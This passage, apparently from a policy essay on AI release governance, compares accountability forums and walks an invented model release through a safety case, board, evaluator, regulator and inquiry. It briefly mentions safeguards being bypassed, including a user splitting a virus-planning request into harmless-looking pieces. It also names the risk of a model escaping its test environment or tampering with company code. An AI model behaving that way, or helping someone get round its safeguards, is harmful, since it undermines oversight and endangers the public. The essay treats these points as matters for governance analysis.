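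The forecasters answered many questions and soon learned whether they were right, whereas an executive can't learn from a series of catastrophes. But the owner of a release could estimate the chance of outcomes that will be known within months, such as outside testers defeating the safeguards within 90 days. Reviewers could score those forecasts and judge the reasoning behind the larger decision. The laboratory evidence needs some caution, because a student who risks embarrassment in an experiment is under much less pressure than an executive with a billion-dollar launch.

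### Several forums at once

A named owner may have to satisfy several forums with different expectations. Jonathan Koppell studied this problem in 2005 at ICANN, the nonprofit that manages the internet's address system. The US Commerce Department expected ICANN to carry out its delegated task, internet users wanted a say, and businesses wanted decisions that suited them. ICANN let users around the world elect five directors in 2000 but abolished those elections two years later. When it approved seven new address endings, such as .info and .biz, Congress held hearings on complaints that the choice had been arbitrary.

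Koppell distinguished five senses of accountability: openness, facing consequences, doing what a principal wants, following rules, and meeting the public's needs. An organisation that tries to be accountable in all five senses swings between its critics' demands and may satisfy none of them, a condition he called "multiple accountabilities disorder".

AI companies already face similar conflicts. An auditor may want a test published while the federal government wants it classified, and investors may want a release that the safety committee would rather delay. In a 2000 experiment by Melanie Green, Penny Visser and Tetlock, people who answered to two opposed audiences sometimes worked out careful compromises, but they also tried to put off the decision or pass it to someone else. The owner might react in the same ways. One way to limit such avoidance is to settle beforehand which forum decides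 which question, so that an owner can't use an auditor's approval to avoid a safety committee's objection.

### Inquiries that do not punish

In aviation, a body that cannot punish anyone investigates why accidents happen. Under international rules, the sole aim of an air-accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and it does not apportion blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board does this work. The aviation regulator, the FAA, can suspend a pilot's licence, and courts can award damages. However, a court hearing a damages claim may not admit the board's final report as evidence.

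Aviation separates collecting safety reports from punishing pilots, partly because people say more when they can't lose their licence for it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew never heard about it. The FAA then set up a confidential reporting system, but pilots distrusted it because the agency could also punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

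Separation also lets the investigators criticise the regulator. In 1974 Congress took the safety board out of the Department of Transportation, which contains the FAA, because the regulator's own mistakes might have contributed to a crash. Someone other than Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI Safety Board should investigate AI accidents, because the board would examine models before release and might have its own judgement to defend.

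Thompson's study of the September 11 commission shows how an inquiry can go too far in avoiding individual blame. The commission deliberately blamed no individual, and one of its chairs later said that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart". Its report criticised a "failure of imagination" and agencies' failure to share information, but did not identify who had failed to share it, so readers could not tell which jobs needed to change.

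Air-accident reports avoid this weakness. They usually leave out the crew's names but describe what the captain and first officer did, often second by second. Someone investigating an AI company could do the same by describing what the on-call engineer saw, what the manager left out of the summary and what the chief executive asked. A regulator or court could still gather its own evidence and punish anyone who hid a result. The protection would cover honest mistakes, few of which the company's staff would probably report to a body that could end their careers.

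### Trials that would settle the choice

AI companies could test named ownership on their many smaller decisions, such as updates to a model or new permissions for internal agents. For six months, a company could assign a random half of these decisions to a named owner with a five-part record and leave the rest to its usual committee. An outside team would count the objections staff raised beforehand, the decisions that changed as a result and the faults that appeared later. If naming works, the owners should change more decisions and let through fewer faults. If the critics are right, the records will get longer and staff will raise fewer objections.

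To find out whether staff are keeping problems from the named owners, the company could have an outsider run a confidential channel for reporting near misses, as NASA does for pilots. If staff reported many problems there that they hadn't told the owners about, that would be a sign that they were afraid of the owners.

A quicker experiment would borrow Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Researchers could give managers from several companies the same invented release file, with a serious warning deep inside it. One group would learn before reading the file that they must explain their decision to reviewers whose views they didn't know. A second group would know that their chief executive wanted the release, and a third would hear about the review only after deciding. The researchers would compare how many in each group noticed the warning and delayed the model.

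None of these trials can reproduce the fear of losing a career or going to prison over a single decision. British banking may eventually supply better evidence of its effects. Six of the 23 cases the FCA opened in the second half of 2025 concern only individuals, according to Latham & Watkins. If one of them ends with a penalty for a manager who neglected a danger in the business, researchers could see whether managers elsewhere start to challenge more decisions or just keep more paperwork.

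## One release decision taken through a combined design

A board, an outside evaluator, a regulator and an inquiry could all examine the same release, each making up for some of the others' weaknesses. The following case is invented, including both companies and all the test results.

Alder, an AI company, wants to release a model called Alder 4. In its tests, people with no training in biology used the model to plan how to make a dangerous virus, and they did much better than people using the previous model. Nobody knows whether they could carry out the plans in a laboratory. Alder has added safeguards that make the model refuse such requests. Its rival Birch is about three weeks ahead with a similar model.

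Two members of Alder's staff object in writing. A biologist thinks the company ended the planning test before the hardest stage. An engineer points out that Alder tested the safeguards on an earlier version of the model. The chief executive is responsible for the decision, and both objections go into the decision record.

### The safety case

Alder must first write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In industries such as nuclear power and rail, regulators often have to approve a safety case before they license an operator. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts.

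| Part | What it states | Alder's version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The conditions under which the argument holds | Customers use the model only through Alder's servers, with the safeguards on |
| Objective | What "safe enough" means | A chance below 1 in 10 million a year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths |
| Argument | Why the model meets the objective | The safeguards stop nearly everyone, and anyone who gets past them still needs laboratory skills |
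| Evidence | The support for each claim | The planning test, and 60 attempts to get past the safeguards, of which 3 succeeded |

A published safety report might contain the same results, but a safety case must also explain why they are good enough. Its readers assume the model is unsafe until the argument convinces them. Alder would have to explain why 3 successes in 60 is acceptable, and why a test of an earlier version is useful evidence about this one. Following its own safety framework wouldn't be enough, because Alder would also have to justify the framework's thresholds.

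Critics doubt that safety cases suit frontier AI. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers designed safety cases for mature technologies, and that they cannot rule out dangers nobody has thought of. They worry that a safety case may create a false sense of safety. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) draws on the older field of safety assurance and finds significant limitations in the approach AI alignment researchers have taken so far. Buhl and colleagues accept that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

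Alder's objective, which comes from a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, looks far more precise than the evidence allows, because sixty attempts can't come close to establishing a chance of 1 in 10 million. Alder would do better to choose an objective that evaluators can check, such as the highest acceptable rate at which skilled testers get past the safeguards. It should also admit that any estimate of deaths is largely a guess.

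The company should also list choices that readers might not notice. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that nobody requires companies to disclose decisions that affect a model's safety, such as when to stop testing. The biologist's objection concerns one such choice.

Despite these weaknesses, a safety case is worth having because it gives a forum specific claims to question. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI wants structured safety documentation to be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but it treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

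### Thirty days and an inquiry

The steps before release take 30 days, the maximum length of the voluntary federal review. An independent body picks the company's evaluator by lot and pays it from a shared pool.

| | Safety case | Board committee | Outside evaluator | Regulator | Inquiry after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The team that wrote the case, to an internal review team | The chief executive | The staff who ran the tests | The company, the committee's chair and the evaluator | Everyone involved, including the regulator |
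| What the forum sees | The case and the raw results | The same, and both objectors in person | The exact model, its logs and any staff | All of this, and Birch's results | All the records, including the regulator's |
| Days | 3 | 5 | 12 | 10 | 90 |
| What it can impose | Return of an incomplete case | Refusal or delay | An objection, which holds the release until the regulator rules | Conditions, a partial release or a hold of up to 45 days | Recommendations that need a public reply |
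| Who can override it | The chief executive, in writing | Nobody inside the company | The regulator | A court | Nobody can change its findings |
| What it publishes | Nothing yet | The vote, and whether staff objected | Its conclusion, and whether anyone redacted evidence | Its decision and reasons | A report that gives job titles instead of names |

The committee reviews the case before the evaluator does, because a refusal would spare everyone else the work. It questions both objectors and votes three to one to let the case go forward, on condition that the evaluator tests the safeguards on the version Alder plans to release.

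The evaluator gets past the safeguards in 12 of 60 attempts, compared with Alder's 3. Late training had weakened a filter, as the engineer had feared. The evaluator objects to the release, but 12 days is too short to settle the biologist's question about the planning test.

The regulator asks Birch for the same test results, which show that Birch's safeguards work. It then lets Alder release the model to vetted customers, such as hospitals and software companies, but delays the general release. Partial release has a recent precedent. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the Trump administration, initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to a few organisations that the federal government had vetted. Alder repairs the filter in 40 days. The evaluator then gets past it only twice in 60 attempts, and everyone can use the model from day 70.

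Eight months later, police arrest a man who used Alder 4 to plan the hardest stage of making a virus. He had split his request into harmless-looking pieces. Nobody is hurt. The inquiry finds that a longer planning test would probably have revealed the problem, and that the regulator accepted the short test because it was running out of time.

### Removing one step at a time

Without the safety case, the committee would receive only test results, and the biologist would have to prove that the model was dangerous. Thiokol's engineers similarly had to prove that launching was unsafe on the night before Challenger's launch.

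Without a board committee, the chief executive would decide alone whether to take the engineer seriously, with Birch three weeks ahead. Nobody else could halt internal use on the day a problem appeared.

The regulator would have relied on Alder's figure of 3 in 60 if no outside evaluator had repeated the test. Alder had tested the wrong version and had little reason to look again, so it could report that figure without lying. The US aviation regulator depended on Boeing's staff in much the same way.

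Without a regulator, Alder could have released the model despite the evaluator's objection, just as Meta can reject its Oversight Board's recommendations. Even if Alder had been cautious, it would have known nothing about Birch's safeguards.

Without an inquiry, perhaps nobody would have connected the arrest with the biologist's objection, and the regulator would hardly have wanted to. Other companies might have kept using the same short test, just as TWA's crew never heard about United's near miss.

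An invented case can be written so that every step catches a problem. This exercise therefore explains the design but cannot prove that it works. Adding steps could weaken each one if the committee passes a doubtful model because the evaluator will review it next. Publishing each body's conclusion separately would help, because a committee that kept passing models the evaluator then failed would soon look careless.

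### Deadlock and missed deadlines

If the committee splits evenly, Alder cannot release the model, since a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe.

It is harder to decide what should happen when a regulator misses its deadline. Under OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, the company could then release the model. Khan points out that such a review would bind companies only to the extent that the agency could keep up with their releases. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, considers the current $15 million budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, too small for systematic reviews, and wants at least $100 million a year. If a missed deadline instead counted as a refusal, an understaffed agency could block every model without giving a reason.

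The default should therefore follow the evaluator's finding. If the evaluator had no objection, Alder could release the model when the regulator's ten days ran out. If the evaluator had objected, the release would stay on hold for up to 45 days, and the head of the agency would have to explain the delay publicly.

### Emergencies, appeals and wrongful stops

The United States has already used an emergency stop without clear rules. On 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. According to Sexton, another company had found a way past the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government eventually lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had made the model safe.

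The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on audits and incident reports, also contains emergency powers. Under the bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The bill also sets time limits:

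- A licensed verifier who finds such a risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours.
- A provisional order lasts up to 45 days.
- The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
- A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on a new finding.

At the hearing, the secretary must show that the evidence supports the order. But the secretary may choose the hearing officer, and the courts generally could not review a provisional order before a final one replaced it. A secretary who wanted to punish a company could therefore stop its model for about six weeks before a judge considered the case.

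Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, reports that under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Involving a judge from the start protects companies better but could be too slow in an emergency. *Who Can Say No?* suggests a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend. In the combined design, the regulator could stop any model for seven days on its own authority, and only a judge could extend the stop.

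Alder could also appeal against the ordinary 45-day hold. A specialist court would rule within 14 days, and the hold would stay in force until then. The regulator would have to justify its decision. The court should strike out any condition unrelated to the danger in the safety case. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government that vets models before release could extract concessions from companies, including restrictions on speech.

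A successful appeal would not return the lost sales. If the government compensated companies for every mistaken hold, officials would hesitate when the evidence was uncertain, which is when a hold is most useful. The government should pay only if the court finds that officials acted in bad faith or ignored evidence they had. For honest mistakes, lifting the hold quickly is a better remedy. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have 14 days to answer a company's request to lift an order.

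### Secrets

Alder's evaluator can publish that 12 of 60 attempts succeeded but should keep the method secret. The FRONTIER Act has a useful rule for disputes about secrecy. An official who redacts a published order must describe the kind of material removed and justify the omission. The current federal framework is itself secret, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

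Outsiders also need to know that the evaluator tested the model customers receive. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, observes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) that outsiders currently can't confirm this. The evaluator could record a digital fingerprint of the version it tested and check it against the version on Alder's servers. This check would have exposed Alder's mistake on the first day.

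### Internal use before release

By the time Alder writes its safety case, its staff have been using Alder 4 to write code for two months. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suggest that companies may largely lack internal rules for decisions about this kind of use.

The company should therefore write a shorter safety case before internal use begins. It would cover different dangers, such as the model escaping its test environment or tampering with the company's code. The committee would have two days to refuse, and the evaluator and regulator would receive copies. Neither the evaluator nor the regulator could delay ordinary internal use, but the regulator could still use its seven-day emergency stop. A large training run would need a similar document, though it could contain little more than a plan and results from earlier models.

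### Who reviews the reviewers

*Who Can Say No?* accepts that "there is no last checker, only the next one." In Alder's case, the regulator reads the committee's minutes, and a second team repeats a random fifth of the evaluator's tests. A court and the legislature review the regulator. Each body also records its decisions not to act, so the inquiry can examine them.

The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to send Congress each emergency order within three days, and government auditors to report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. A careless verifier could lose its licence, but the bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they were guilty of wilful misconduct.

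### What the delay costs

Some critics think any approval system would be far too slow. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) notes that companies often develop models in months, while safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the federal review, puts a product cycle at less than 90 days. Alder's 30-day review would fit within that cycle, but the full 70 days would take up most of it.

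The delay costs society less than it costs Alder in lost sales, because some customers will use Birch's model instead. Suppose that society loses $20 million in benefits for each day that nobody can use Alder 4, and $10 million for each day that only vetted customers can. These figures, like the others in this calculation, are illustrative. The 30-day review then costs $600 million and the 40 days of repairs cost $400 million, for a total of $1 billion.

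Let p be the chance that Alder 4 causes a catastrophe if Alder releases it unrepaired, H the harm from that catastrophe, and r the share of the risk that the repairs remove. The expected harm avoided is p × r × H. The table assumes that the repairs remove half the risk.

| Chance of catastrophe without repairs | Expected harm avoided if H is $100 billion | Expected harm avoided if H is $1 trillion |
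|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 million | $500 million |
| 1% | $500 million | $5 billion |
| 2% | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 10% | $5 billion | $50 billion |

The delay is worth its cost if the chance of the smaller catastrophe is above 2%, or the chance of the larger one is above 0.2%. Reasonable experts could put Alder 4 on either side of these figures, so the regulator can't decide from the calculation alone. It does suggest that a catastrophe costing $1 billion, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for damage, would not justify this delay on financial grounds even if it were certain, because the repairs would avoid only $500 million in expected harm. Liability can deal with much of the harm at that level.

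The result depends heavily on Birch. If its safeguards were as weak as Alder's, an attacker could use Birch's model instead, and holding Alder back might remove only a tenth of the risk. The chance of the $100 billion catastrophe would then have to exceed 10% to justify the delay. If the regulator held both models, the cost would double to $2 billion, but the repairs would again remove half the risk, so a chance above 4% would be enough. A common rule is therefore very valuable, even though it delays more models.

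The review would still have cost $600 million if Alder 4 had passed. An embedded evaluator could start while the company was finishing its own tests, which might save 12 days, or $240 million. But the evaluator would have to repeat any test that a late change to the model could affect.

### What can start now

| What it takes | Parts of the design |
|---|---|
| Publication by one company | A summary of each safety case, the names of those who hold each power, and the committee's votes |
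| A contract or a change to the company's rules | The committee's right to refuse, the evaluator's access and freedom to publish, tests on the exact version, and a short safety case before internal use |
| A law | Evidence from rivals, the regulator's hold, emergency stops, appeals with deadlines, protection for objectors, and an inquiry that can demand records |

A company could also agree by contract to delay a release when its evaluator objects. Until a regulator exists to rule on the objection, the decision would go back to the board committee. A company that signed alone would give its rivals extra time, so *Who Can Say No?* recommends that these binding stops take effect only once a set number of companies have signed. The companies would probably need the government's assurance that the agreement did not break competition law.

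An American president could not create the regulator's part by executive order alone. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a permit system would need a new law or a basis in an existing one. Britain would also need a law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of any power to halt deployment among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The EU can already restrict a model but would have to add an approval step.

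The FRONTIER Act would supply the emergency powers but, as Sexton notes, would not require anyone to decide whether a model should be blocked before it reaches the public. It also lacks whistleblower protections for Alder's two objectors. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that employees could report incidents to the government, but without the protections in the earlier House draft. Khan also warns that if Congress overrides state laws before federal evaluators have working methods, there may be a period when neither system works.

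### Who would still object

The regulator is there for companies whose committees are less careful than Alder's. Defenders of company boards could say that Alder's committee had already dealt with the problem by ordering the test that found the weak filter, and that the regulator added ten days and a political risk to a decision the directors could have made after reading the evaluator's report. They would be right about a committee this careful.

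Those who favour a public regulator would complain that the regulator reviews the model last and has only ten days, so it depends on other people's tests. They would want it to see the model earlier, and many would object to any default that lets a company release a model because officials were late. More staff would address part of this complaint, but a longer review would delay every release.

Supporters of independent auditors might accept the evaluator's role but distrust the officials who can overrule it. A government that wanted Alder 4 on the market quickly could dismiss its objection, and the evaluator could only publish its disagreement. Giving the evaluator a final veto would remove that danger, but it would let an unelected body overrule the government.

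Believers in permissionless innovation would object that every frontier model has to wait because a few might be dangerous. Those who want public consent would object that officials and experts decided how much risk was acceptable, and that nobody asked the public before Alder trained the model. A citizens' assembly could decide the acceptable level of risk before training, but its members would have to rely on the same uncertain estimates as the regulator.
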